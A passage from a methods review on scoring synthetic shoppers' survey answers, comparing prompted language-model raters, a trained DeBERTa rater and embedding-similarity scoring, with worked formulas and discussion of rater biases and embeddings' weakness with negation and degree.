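Weighting improved the scores in nearly every setting for the advertisements and congressional statements, and in most settings for the survey answers. With weighting and five examples, rating texts one at a time did at least about as well as asking the model to compare pairs, and it took far fewer calls. The best correlations with the human positions were 0.87 for the survey answers, 0.92 for the advertisements and 0.66 for the congressional statements. Direct ratings by human experts correlated with the same positions at 0.77 for the survey answers and 0.85 for the advertisements.

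The human positions also contain errors. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of survey answers that the human positions and the best model ranked in opposite orders, and asked four people to judge them without knowing which ranking came from the model. Leaving aside ties, the majority agreed with the model in all but one case. This suggests that the correlations understate how well the model scored the texts, but it doesn't establish that the model was more accurate overall, because two of the four judges had co-written the paper and the pairs were extreme disagreements.

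Weighting helps less when the model puts nearly all the probability on one rating. If it gives "4" a probability of 0.99, the weighted average will be close to 4. Llama 3.3 70B did this on the advertisements, and its weighted scores still clustered around a few values. Reasoning before the rating can have the same effect, since the reasoning has usually determined the number by the time the model writes the digit. Licht and colleagues avoided step-by-step reasoning because earlier work had shown that it can concentrate the probability on one option.

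Another limit is access to token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine digits was missing from the list. The loss may be small, because a missing digit must be less probable than any token on the list. Licht and colleagues did get results from GPT-4o comparable to those from the open models.

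The rater can also write out a distribution, for example "3: 10%, 4: 60%, 5: 30%". This works with any model, but the model generates the percentages as text, and they may not match its underlying probabilities. Kreutner and colleagues tested written distributions for simulating survey respondents. These came closer to the human distributions than choosing a single option did in all four surveys, clearly so in three. Reading the probabilities of the first token made the match much worse in two German surveys, and Kreutner and colleagues advise against it.

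That advice is consistent with Licht and colleagues' results, because the two tasks use the probabilities differently. In a simulation, the probabilities have to represent how people in a group differ from one another, while in rating they represent uncertainty about one text. A model that does the first poorly may still do the second well. To get a panel's rating distribution, the researcher should add up the probabilities for each scale point across answers, because rounding each answer's weighted average to a whole number would discard them.

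### Training a smaller rater

A researcher with human labels can train a rater for the task instead of writing a prompt. Licht and colleagues used the coders' pairwise choices to train DeBERTa-v3-large, an older language model less than a hundredth the size of the largest model they prompted. The trained model scored one text at a time. The table gives the rank correlations with the human positions.

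| | Survey answers | Advertisements | Congressional statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, 500 pairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Training helped most with the congressional statements, where prompted models did worst. Grandstanding is hard to define in a few lines, and labelled pairs may convey it better than instructions can. But training mostly improved the ranking. On all three datasets, DeBERTa trained with 2,000 pairs had a higher typical error than the best prompted model.

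The trained model's scores also don't map directly onto a survey's 1-to-5 scale, so the researcher needs a second labelled sample to decide where each point begins. Collecting two thousand comparisons for one question makes sense if a company repeats the survey every month or if prompted raters handle the concept badly. A prompt is usually enough for a single purchase-intent question.

### Biases from the numbers and the layout

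Most research on bias in model ratings looks at ratings of the quality of longer texts, such as summaries and chatbot replies. Some of these biases come from the form of the prompt, and they are likely to affect ratings of survey answers too, because the rater still has to pick a number from a list.

Rater models can be sensitive to the direction of the scale. Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst rating, and then converted the scores back. A rater that followed the labels would give the same judgments either way. To allow for random variation, they compared agreement between the two directions with agreement between two runs in the usual direction. For five-point ratings of news summaries, GPT-4o mini's ratings matched 90% of the time between two runs in the usual direction and 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. For the newer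 GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven models and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases.

This matters for questionnaires that run from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree". The researcher can have the model rate the labelled sample in both directions, subtract the reversed scores from 6, and see which version is closer to the coders' scores. The researcher can also average the two directions, though this doubles the number of calls. In Kim and colleagues' tests, averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but rank correlation rose by at most 0.04.

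The order in which the prompt lists the scale points can also affect the rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in each of five positions. An unbiased rater would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the five positions almost equally often. In an ordinary prompt that lists the points from 1 to 5, a preference for the last position would raise ratings.

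Rating the same text under several random orders and averaging the results reduces this bias. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that agreement with human ratings improved mainly for strongly biased models, which supports testing for the bias first and making extra calls only if it appears. They also found that the order of the criteria changed the scores when one prompt asked for ratings on several. A survey with several questions about one answer should therefore use a separate call for each question.

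Models may return certain numbers more often than others even when there is nothing to rate. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) asked five models for random numbers within a scoring range. The Llama model tended to return the highest numbers, and Gemma tended to return numbers at both ends. These tendencies changed with the range and also when the prompt described the scoring task. A correction estimated on one survey question may therefore be wrong for another.

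The length of the scale also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed best with the people on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10, although the best scale varied by task. Both groups could use fractions, so the study did not test the usual five whole numbers. Still, it gives no reason to have the rater use a finer scale than the questionnaire to get more precise scores. Weighted averages provide intermediate values without changing the scale.

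### Preferences for long answers and familiar text

Raters of quality also tend to reward length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier medical experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. In a purchase-intent rating, "I'd never buy it" is a 1 however briefly someone puts it, so length should matter less, provided the prompt makes clear that the number measures intention rather than the quality of the answer.

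Answer length could still affect the scores indirectly. A rater may give the objections in synthetic shoppers' longer answers more weight than a human reader would. The labelled sample makes this easy to check. If the rater's errors rise or fall with the number of words, length, or something related to it, is affecting the scores.

Models also tend to prefer their own writing. Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. Comparing rankings of the same answer matters because a model may rank its own answer highly when that answer is the best one. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes the same point about scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for answer quality by subtracting a trusted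 reference score from the score a model gives itself, and it found self-preference in reasoning models too.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to survey answers. A model rating purchase intent has to judge what a shopper wants, rather than which text is best, as it would when ranking medical advice. A preference for familiar prose would not obviously push that rating up or down, and would raise it only if the model confused a good answer with a favourable one. Short answers also give a model less text from which to recognise its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference was stronger when a model identified a text as its own, and that it grew with length on a medical and a coding benchmark. For a two-sentence survey answer, the wording of the examples and the order of the scale are more likely sources of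 error.

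## Scoring an answer by its similarity to reference statements

Similarity scoring replaces the rater model with a calculation that needs no prompt and always gives the same score for the same embeddings. The reference statements define what each number means, as labels and examples do in a rater's prompt.

Maier and colleagues cite two precursors, zero-shot text classification and anchoring vignettes. In zero-shot text classification, a program sorts texts into categories using only the categories' names or descriptions, without labelled examples. Anchoring vignettes, which come from survey research, are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate them on the same scale they use for themselves, and researchers use those ratings to correct for differences in how people use the scale. Reference statements also tie a scale to concrete text, but the researcher decides which point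 on the scale each statement represents.

Related work compares questionnaire items with one another. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) draws on a theory that the meaning of the questions largely predicts survey responses. In its tests, language models did not always beat simple baselines based on embedding similarity.

### From five similarities to a rating distribution

Let *u* be the embedding of the answer and *a*ᵣ the embedding of the statement for scale point *r*. Their cosine similarity is

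*c*(*r*) = (*u* · *a*ᵣ) / (|*u*| |*a*ᵣ|).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The bars mean the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the earlier example of (3, 4) and (4, 3), the formula gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Maier and colleagues subtract the smallest of the five similarities from all of them and rescale the results to sum to 1. If *m* is the smallest similarity, the probability of scale point *r* is

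*p*(*r*) = [*c*(*r*) − *m*] / [*c*(1) + *c*(2) + *c*(3) + *c*(4) + *c*(5) − 5*m*].

Suppose the body-wash answer has similarities of 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.50 with the reference statements for scores 1 to 5. The table shows the result without subtraction, with subtraction, and with an optional sharpening step.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | |
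| Divided by their sum, 2.15 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.209 | 0.242 | 0.233 | 3.25 |
| Similarity minus 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.20 | |
| Divided by their sum, 0.65 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.308 | 3.83 |
| Differences squared | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0225 | 0.0484 | 0.0400 | |
| Divided by their sum, 0.1173 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.192 | 0.413 | 0.341 | 4.04 |

Without subtraction, the distribution is nearly flat, and its mean of 3.25 is close to 3, the mean of a completely flat distribution. Real similarities can be even closer together. Vera Pichardo found that the highest and lowest of the five values for one answer typically differ by only 0.05 to 0.10.

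The last two rows use a parameter *T*. Like a rater model's temperature, it sharpens the distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1. At *T* = 0.5 the power 1/*T* is 2, and squaring the differences gives the same result as squaring the probabilities. Maier and colleagues used *T* = 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

Subtraction always leaves one scale point with a probability of zero. This matters little for the body-wash answer, which nobody would score as a 1. But for a lukewarm answer, a tiny difference in similarity can determine whether 1 or 5 gets zero probability. If every answer in a panel is favourable, the panel may contain no 1s, even though a few people in a real sample would choose 1.

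The parameter ε (epsilon) is meant to offset this by adding a small amount to only the lowest difference before the rescaling. With ε = 0.05, the differences become 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.20. The probability of a 1 rises from 0 to 0.07, and the mean falls to 3.63. An ε above 0.08 would make a 1 more probable than a 2, even though the statement for 1 is the worst match. Maier and colleagues set ε to 0.

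They also averaged over six sets of reference statements, which reduces the problem. Suppose a second set gives the same answer similarities of 0.41, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.56. The lowest value now belongs to scale point 2. Subtracting it from each similarity leaves 0.01, 0, 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, and dividing these by their sum gives the distribution 0.026, 0, 0.179, 0.385 and 0.410, with a mean of 4.15. Averaging the two distributions gives 0.013, 0.062, 0.205, 0.362 and 0.359, with a mean of 3.99. No scale point has a probability of zero in the average, but one would if the same point had the lowest similarity in both sets.

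Vera Pichardo's variant stretches the differences and then applies an exponential function:

1. Subtract the smallest similarity and divide by the range, here 0.52 − 0.30 = 0.22. This is called min-max scaling, and it gives 0, 0.364, 0.682, 1 and 0.909.
2. Divide each value by a temperature of 0.15, which gives 0, 2.42, 4.55, 6.67 and 6.06.
3. Raise *e* to each of those powers, which gives 1, 11.3, 94.2, 785.8 and 428.6.
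4. Divide by their sum, 1,320.9. The probabilities are 0.001, 0.009, 0.071, 0.595 and 0.325.
5. Take the mean, 4.23, and round it to 4.

Steps 2 to 4 are a softmax, a standard way of turning any set of numbers into probabilities. It never produces an exact zero, but at a temperature of 0.15 the best match always gets 786 times the probability of the worst. This temperature is not comparable with Maier and colleagues' *T*, because the two formulas use temperature differently.

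The same five similarities have produced means of 3.25, 3.83, 4.04 and 4.23, so a difference in means between two studies may come from the formula alone.

Maier and colleagues' formula also limits how extreme a score can be. Suppose a shopper is certain to buy, and the similarities rise in equal steps from the statement for 1 to the statement for 5. The formula gives probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean of 4.0. An equally firm refusal to buy would get 2.0. A score near either end of the scale requires the answer to be much more similar to the matching statement than to its neighbours. Vera Pichardo's variant would give the first shopper 4.77.

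### Why an off-topic answer can get a confident score

A little algebra shows what the subtraction does. Scale all the embeddings to length 1, which leaves the angles unchanged. Each similarity is then simply *u* · *a*ᵣ, and if *a*ₘ is the embedding of the least similar statement,

*c*(*r*) − *m* = *u* · *a*ᵣ − *u* · *a*ₘ = *u* · (*a*ᵣ − *a*ₘ).

Subtracting to get *a*ᵣ − *a*ₘ removes anything the two statements share, such as the topic of buying a product, which is useful because the shared topic doesn't indicate the rating. The result still contains every difference between the statements, including their vocabulary, length and tone as well as their degree of enthusiasm.

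The subtraction also discards the evidence that an answer is about buying. Adding the same amount to all five similarities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the distribution unchanged because it depends only on their relative spacing. Suppose a synthetic shopper replies "The train leaves at noon", and the similarities are 0.100, 0.108, 0.115, 0.122 and 0.120. The differences between them are exactly one tenth of those for the body-wash answer, so the reply gets the same distribution and the same mean of 3.83. Vera Pichardo's variant gives both texts 4.23, because min-max scaling removes the same information.

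Some off-topic replies would get scores that look even more certain. If the similarities were 0.100, 0.100, 0.101, 0.100 and 0.100, Maier and colleagues' formula would give a score of 3 a probability of 100%, and Vera Pichardo's would give it 99.5%, even though the similarities differ by at most 0.001. If all five similarities were equal, both formulas would divide zero by zero, so a program needs a rule for that case.

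A confidence measure calculated from the final distribution cannot detect the problem. Vera Pichardo's measure is based on entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal:

confidence = 1 + [*p*(1) log₂ *p*(1) + … + *p*(5) log₂ *p*(5)] / log₂ 5.

Confidence runs from 0 for a flat distribution to 1 for complete certainty. In Vera Pichardo's tests, answers with higher confidence were more often correct, so the measure is useful for answers that belong on the scale. But the body-wash answer and the remark about the train would both get 0.44, not far below the average of 0.50 for his human-written answers.

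Setting ε above zero does not help either. With ε = 0.05, the remark about the train would have a 43% chance of being a 1, only because the reference statement for 1 was the least similar to it. Because ε is a fixed amount, it affects the result most when the similarities differ least.

The researcher should therefore save the raw similarities and check each answer's highest similarity and the gap between its highest and lowest. If either is unusually low, that is a reason to read the answer. The human-labelled sample can show what is usual, but a cutoff may not work for other texts. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, looked for the cosine cutoff that best separated sentence pairs with the same meaning from pairs with opposite meanings. The best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few.

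Refusals are harder to catch with similarity scoring than with a rater model. The answer "I'm an AI, so I don't buy products" is about buying and contains a negation, so it may be close to the reference statements for 1 and 2. It would then be scored as if it came from a shopper with little interest in the product. Similarity scoring has no equivalent of the rater's X option, so refusals need a separate check before scoring. A short call to a rater model could do this, but the procedure would then need a prompt.

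### Spread that comes from the conversion

If all 200 shoppers in a synthetic panel write the same body-wash answer, a rater model that always gives it a 4 produces 200 fours, with no spread. Maier and colleagues' formula gives each shopper the distribution 0, 0.123, 0.231, 0.338 and 0.308 over ratings 1 to 5, so the panel has the same distribution. Its standard deviation is 1.0, about the same as in the human panel used earlier to illustrate KS similarity, where 3, 5, 17, 40 and 35% of people chose those ratings.

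Under similarity scoring, the cumulative distribution for the identical answers differs from that human panel's by at most 10 percentage points, at scale point 3, so the KS similarity is 0.90. The rater's 200 fours would get 0.65. Neither set of scores contains any information about how shoppers differ, because these shoppers all gave the same answer. A realistic distribution from similarity scoring is therefore weak evidence that the model has reproduced the variety of human opinion.

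Some of the spread within one answer is legitimate because readers could reasonably disagree about the text. But few would give the body-wash answer a 2 or a 3, where the formula puts 35% of the probability. The distribution first suggested for this answer, which put all the probability on 3, 4 and 5, has a standard deviation of 0.56. The rest of the spread arises because the similarities differ only slightly, and the formula cannot turn such small differences into a narrow distribution.

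A simple calculation separates the two sources for a whole panel:

panel variance = average variance within answers + variance of the answers' means.

Suppose half the panel writes the body-wash answer, which has a mean of 3.83 and a variance of 1.0, and the other half writes a less enthusiastic answer with a mean of 2.83 and the same variance. The variance between the two means is 0.25, so the panel's total variance is 1.25. Four fifths of that would remain even if every shopper wrote the same text. Reporting the variance within answers and the variance between their means separately would let readers see how much the synthetic shoppers differ.

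The settings change the first part directly. For the identical answers, *T* = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.87, and Vera Pichardo's softmax reduces it to 0.62. His final rounding reduces it to zero, because every copy of the answer becomes a 4. A researcher could adjust *T* until the panel's spread matches human data without making the simulated people any more varied.

### Why embeddings capture topic better than negation or degree

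The method needs embeddings to separate "I'd buy it" from "I wouldn't buy it", and "probably" from "definitely". These distinctions are harder for an embedding to capture than the difference between soap and trains. Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and words with opposite meanings often share contexts. For example, "very likely" and "very unlikely" can both come before "that I'd buy it".

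*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MPNet, a widely used embedding model. "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". An answer agreeing that global warming is real could therefore be closer to the reference statement for disagreement than to the one for agreement.

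Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured the problem in eight newer embedding models. He took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence in each pair. When people had rated the two original sentences very dissimilar, the models placed the first closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99% of cases. That is reasonable if similarity means sharing a topic, but it shows how much weight the models give to topic.

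In a harder comparison, using pairs that people considered nearly equivalent, the models placed the first sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases, against 50% for guessing. Cao then tested sentences that combined negation with antonyms, so that two changes could cancel out. The models picked the true paraphrase from three candidates 59% of the time on average, against 33% for guessing. A larger model with seven billion parameters reached 82%, but two other models built on language models did no better than the average. MPNet, an older model, scored 31%, so the global-warming example shows it at its weakest.

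Part of this apparent insensitivity to negation comes from how researchers build the tests. Negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, while paraphrasing it may replace nearly every word. A model that measured only shared wording would therefore place the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase. Frias separated the effects of wording and meaning by writing sentences with the same or the opposite meaning, each in one version close to the original wording and one far from it.

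Frias compared reversals that kept similar wording with restatements that were freely reworded, and the reversals moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons. When he matched the amount of shared wording, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best embedding models then separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test sets had only ten pairs per condition, and one person labeled them. Still, the results suggest that good embeddings reflect negation, but that shared wording often has a larger effect.

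Changes of degree may be harder still. In two other small test sets, Frias used one embedding model to compare altered instructions with faithful rewrites. For negated instructions the AUROC was 0.43 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. For instructions weakened from "must" to "should", it was 0 and 0.13, so the weakened version almost always scored as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. These results may partly reflect the size of the edit, because Frias did not match the wording in these sets and changing one word is about as small an edit as possible. But an answer rated 5 often differs from one rated 4 by an equally small edit, such as "definitely" in place of "probably".

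Similarity may not follow the order of the scale. Vera Pichardo scored an answer that began "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need" against statements about likelihood. The statement for 3 was correctly the closest, but the statement for 1 came next, ahead of those for 2 and 4. The formula doesn't use the fact that 2 lies between 1 and 3, so the probabilities can have two separate peaks.

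### The information is often there, but cosine similarity underuses it

Cosine similarity adds up contributions from all the numbers in an embedding, with no extra weight for those that carry information about negation or degree. Cao used 200 training examples to find which numbers best distinguished true paraphrases from false ones, then gave those numbers more weight, without changing the embedding models. Accuracy on the harder test rose from 59% to 74%, so the information must have been in the embeddings already.

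Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used four older language models to represent the same sentences in different ways. In two of the models, two of these representations had a cosine similarity near zero. Yet simple classifiers performed about equally well with either one on many language tasks. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of an embedding's numbers, which cosine similarity does not reveal.

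Models that match text with pictures or sounds show a similar pattern. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a concept changed the text embedding much less than replacing the concept did. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifted embeddings in a fairly consistent direction, and attributed the failure on negation to how the similarity comparison uses the embeddings.

Embeddings can also contain usable information about degree. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, used BERT embeddings to rank adjectives such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" by intensity. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) uses their best method, which derives one general direction of intensity from the mildest and strongest adjectives on many scales. An adjective whose embedding points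 further in that direction counts as more intense. Reference statements instead define the scale through five separate sentences, each with its own vocabulary.

Another option is to retrain the embedding model. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to place each original near its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. The similarity of "Global warming is real" to the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85. The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54, but the score for finding relevant documents fell from 43 to 36.

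That training treats "I will probably go" as a match for "I will go", because the aim was to separate both from "I will not go". On survey answers, a model trained this way might be better at telling a 2 from a 4 but worse at telling a 4 from a 5.

### Tests for negation, hedging and irrelevant text

A researcher can check for these faults with a few dozen invented answers. To test negation, the answers should vary in wording and meaning separately, as in Frias's design. For the reference statement "It's very likely that I'd buy it", one group of four could be:

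| | Wording close to the statement | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy | "It's quite likely that I'd buy it." | "Count me in, I'll pick one up on Saturday." |
| Would not buy | "It isn't likely that I'd buy it." | "No thanks, I'm happy with my old soap." |

Both answers in the top row should score above 3, and both in the bottom row below 3. If the scorer succeeds with the right-hand column but not the left, it is responding to differences in vocabulary and missing the negation. Some of the groups should include positive answers with negative words, such as "I wouldn't say no to it". Vera Pichardo's similarity scores were often wrong for understatements like this, and for mixed answers such as "It was decent but had some issues".

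Testing how a scorer handles hedging requires a series of answers that differ only in degree, such as "I'd definitely buy it", "I'd probably buy it", "I might buy it", "I probably wouldn't buy it" and "I definitely wouldn't buy it". The mean score should fall from each answer to the next. Recording the size of each drop is also useful, because a scorer can order the answers correctly while placing all five between 2.8 and 3.4. Repeating the series with other verbs and products shows whether the result depends on one phrase.

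The researcher can test irrelevant text with the remark about the train, answers to other questions in the same survey, and several kinds of refusal. No score for these texts is correct, so the researcher checks whether their highest similarity or the range of their similarities distinguishes them from ordinary answers. If the refusals overlap with real answers on both measures, a similarity cutoff will not remove them.

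About 30 groups or series give only a rough estimate. If the scorer passes 80% of 30 independent tests, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The tests also need repeating for each embedding model, because results vary between models. On Cao's harder test, the eight models ranged from 47% to 69%. Neither Cao nor Frias tested the commercial embedding models that Maier and colleagues and Vera Pichardo used.

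## Writing the reference statements and choosing the settings

To use similarity scoring, a researcher has to word the reference statements and choose a formula, a temperature and an embedding model. Vera Pichardo tested these choices on a pilot set of 17 human-written answers about satisfaction, likelihood and agreement, then on 69 answers covering eight topics. All the answers concern consumer experiences, and one person rated them. Most of the tests used the variant formula with min-max scaling and a softmax, and Voyage AI's embedding model voyage-3.5-lite. Because the pilot set is so small, a single answer changes a percentage calculated from it by about six points.

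### Formal and concrete wording

The formal statements for satisfaction all followed one template. The statement for a score of 3 was "I am neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The experience was average." Vera Pichardo rewrote them in the words a customer might use. The new statement for 3 begins "It was okay. Nothing special, not bad but not good either," and the new statement for 1 mentions anger, faults and regret. Exact matches rose from 9 of the 17 answers (53%) to 14 (82%).

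Those figures compare each wording at its own best settings. The formal statements did best with a softmax on the raw similarities at a temperature of 0.005, and the concrete ones did best with min-max scaling at a temperature of 0.2. The difference in settings does not explain the gain, because with min-max scaling at 0.2 the formal statements matched only 7 of the 17 answers and the concrete ones matched twice as many.

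The concrete wording also spread the similarities further apart by making the worst match less similar to the answer. The five similarities for an answer might run from 0.78 to 0.83 with the formal statements, and from 0.74 to 0.83 with the concrete ones.

The formal statements left less room for such differences because they were so alike. Their average similarity to one another was about 0.89, against 0.82 for the concrete ones. When all embeddings have length 1, an answer's similarities to two statements cannot differ by more than the distance between the statements' embeddings. If the two statements have a similarity of *s*, that distance is

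√(2 − 2*s*).

This gives 0.47 for *s* = 0.89 and 0.60 for *s* = 0.82, an increase of 28%. The measured range grew by about 80%, which suggests that the new statements also differ in ways that better match the differences between answers.

A wider range of similarities makes the score less sensitive to accidents of wording. If an irrelevant word raises one similarity by 0.02, the change is 40% of a range of 0.05 but only 22% of a range of 0.09. A wider range does not change the score by itself, because min-max scaling removes the size of the range. Statements about five unrelated subjects would also produce a wide range, so a wide range indicates good statements only if they differ mainly in degree.

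The pilot probably overstates the gain. Vera Pichardo rewrote the statements after testing the old ones on the same 17 answers. One of those answers begins "It was okay. Nothing terrible but nothing great", which is very close to the new statement for 3. The new statements were also longer, more emotional and more varied, and the experiment does not show which change helped. Concrete details can also cause errors. The new statement for 5 praises an experience for being fast and easy, which suits an online order better than a restaurant meal.

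### Adding the question, and the query and document settings

Some answers are unclear without the question, but adding it to the reference statements lowered accuracy in Vera Pichardo's test. He put "Question: How satisfied are you? Answer:" in front of each satisfaction statement and did the same for the other topics, leaving the answers unchanged. The likely reason for the drop is that the shared text made the five statements more alike. He did not test adding the question to both the statements and the answers.

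For the other change, Vera Pichardo embedded the answers as queries and the statements as documents, instead of embedding everything as documents. Search queries are usually shorter than documents, so some embedding models built for search embed the two differently to help each query find the right document.

The table gives the number of exact matches for each combination. For the last column, I assume that the 69 answers include the 17 from the pilot.

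| | 17 pilot answers | All 69 answers | The other 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 14 (82%) | 42 (61%) | 28 (54%) |
| Question added | 11 (65%) | 37 (54%) | 26 (50%) |
| Query and document | 15 (88%) | 45 (65%) | 30 (58%) |
| Both changes | 12 (71%) | 43 (62%) | 31 (60%) |

The 69 answers that Vera Pichardo calls "held-out" almost certainly include the 17 pilot answers. He describes the 69 as an expanded set and says he added seven clear-cut answers to the three original topics near the end. Those topics have 26 answers in the final set, so they had 19 before that step, enough for the 17 pilot answers and two more.

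If so, most of the harm from adding the question occurred in the pilot. On the other 52 answers, adding the question lost two matches without the query and document settings and gained one with them. Leaving it out is still the better default, because adding it had no clear benefit.

The query and document settings also made little difference. On the 69 answers, they raised the number of exact matches from 42 to 45, but the number within one point fell from 66 to 63 and the mean absolute error stayed at 0.43. In a later comparison in the same study, the setup with neither change has 45 exact matches instead of 42, which would mean they added none. The settings did widen the range of similarities to about 0.15, which is further evidence that a wider range does not guarantee better scores.

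The expanded set also shows that the pilot overstated how well the method works. With the query and document settings, similarity scoring matched 15 of the 17 pilot answers (88%) but only 5 of the 9 added to the same three topics (56%), even though at least seven of those nine were meant to be clear-cut. It matched 25 of the 43 answers on the five new topics (58%). Because the rates for the two groups of added answers are almost the same, the pilot's higher rate is probably due more to tuning than to easy topics.

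### The softmax temperature

These are the results for six temperatures on the 69 answers, with the query and document settings.

| Temperature | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 65% | 65% | 67% | 65% | 62% | 57% |

The results differ by one answer between 0.05 and 0.20. At 0.05, the closest statement usually gets most of the probability, so choosing that statement would probably work about as well.

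Rounding may explain much of the decline above a temperature of 0.20. Suppose the similarity between a delighted customer's answer and the reference statements rises in equal steps from the statement for 1 to the statement for 5. At 0.20 the mean is 4.61, which rounds to 5, but at 0.25 the distribution is flatter and the mean is 4.45, which rounds to 4.

To test whether the best temperature carries over to a new topic, Vera Pichardo chose the temperature using seven topics and scored the eighth with it, repeating this for each topic. The best temperature was 0.15 in seven of the eight rounds, and exact match over all rounds was 62%. Some agreement between rounds is expected, because any two share most of their tuning answers. In the remaining round, which held out satisfaction, the best temperature for the other seven topics was 0.05. It matched 5 of the 10 satisfaction answers, while 0.20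 matched 9.

A temperature of 0.15 is therefore a reasonable starting point for this formula. Maier and colleagues tried several values of the *T* in their own formula on their purchase surveys and found that values near 1 gave the best KS similarity and the highest correlation with human means. Exact match depends only on the rounded mean, so it is a poor basis for choosing the temperature when a researcher needs a realistic rating distribution.

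### Topics and embedding models

Accuracy varied widely between topics. The table gives the number of answers scored correctly at a temperature of 0.20, with the query and document settings.

| Topic | Answers | Exact match | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Purchase intent | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Value | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Likelihood | 8 | 5 | 8 |
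| Ease | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Trust | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Importance | 9 | 3 | 6 |

With eight to ten answers per topic, these rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 100% for satisfaction and from about 7% to 70% for importance, so the order of the topics in between means little. The size of the errors is more informative. Every error on trust was a single point, but three of the six errors on importance were two points or more, which suggests that the method got the meaning of those answers wrong rather than just confusing neighbouring scores.

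Changing the embedding model helped more than changing the temperature. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which has no query and document settings, matched 53 of the 69 answers (77%) and was never more than one point off. Voyage's model matched 46 (67%) with the query and document settings and 45 without them. Vera Pichardo had developed the statements using Voyage's model, so the advantage cannot come from wording tuned to OpenAI's model.

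Half of the OpenAI model's gain over the results in the table came from ease, where it matched all nine answers. Vera Pichardo suggests that its longer embeddings, 1,536 numbers against 1,024, separate the scale points better. But when Maier and colleagues replaced the same model with its larger version, their results hardly changed. Their test compared whole panels, which could hide improvements on individual answers, but it does not support choosing a model by embedding length.

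Importance stayed at three of nine with both embedding models, which Vera Pichardo attributes to the reference statements. That is plausible, but the two models may share a weakness. Rewriting the statements and scoring a new set of answers would help show whether the statements are the cause.

Another option is to adapt the embedding to opinions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) averaged the embeddings of each participant's written answers and compared the average with statements the participant had rated. Similarity tracked the ratings better with embeddings tuned for preferences than with the original ones. In one survey on abortion, an embedding adjusted to that topic reached a rank correlation above 0.7. Because the study measured how much people liked particular statements, its results are encouraging for similarity scoring but don't show how well an embedding separates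 a 4 from a 5.

### Tuning on the surveys used for testing

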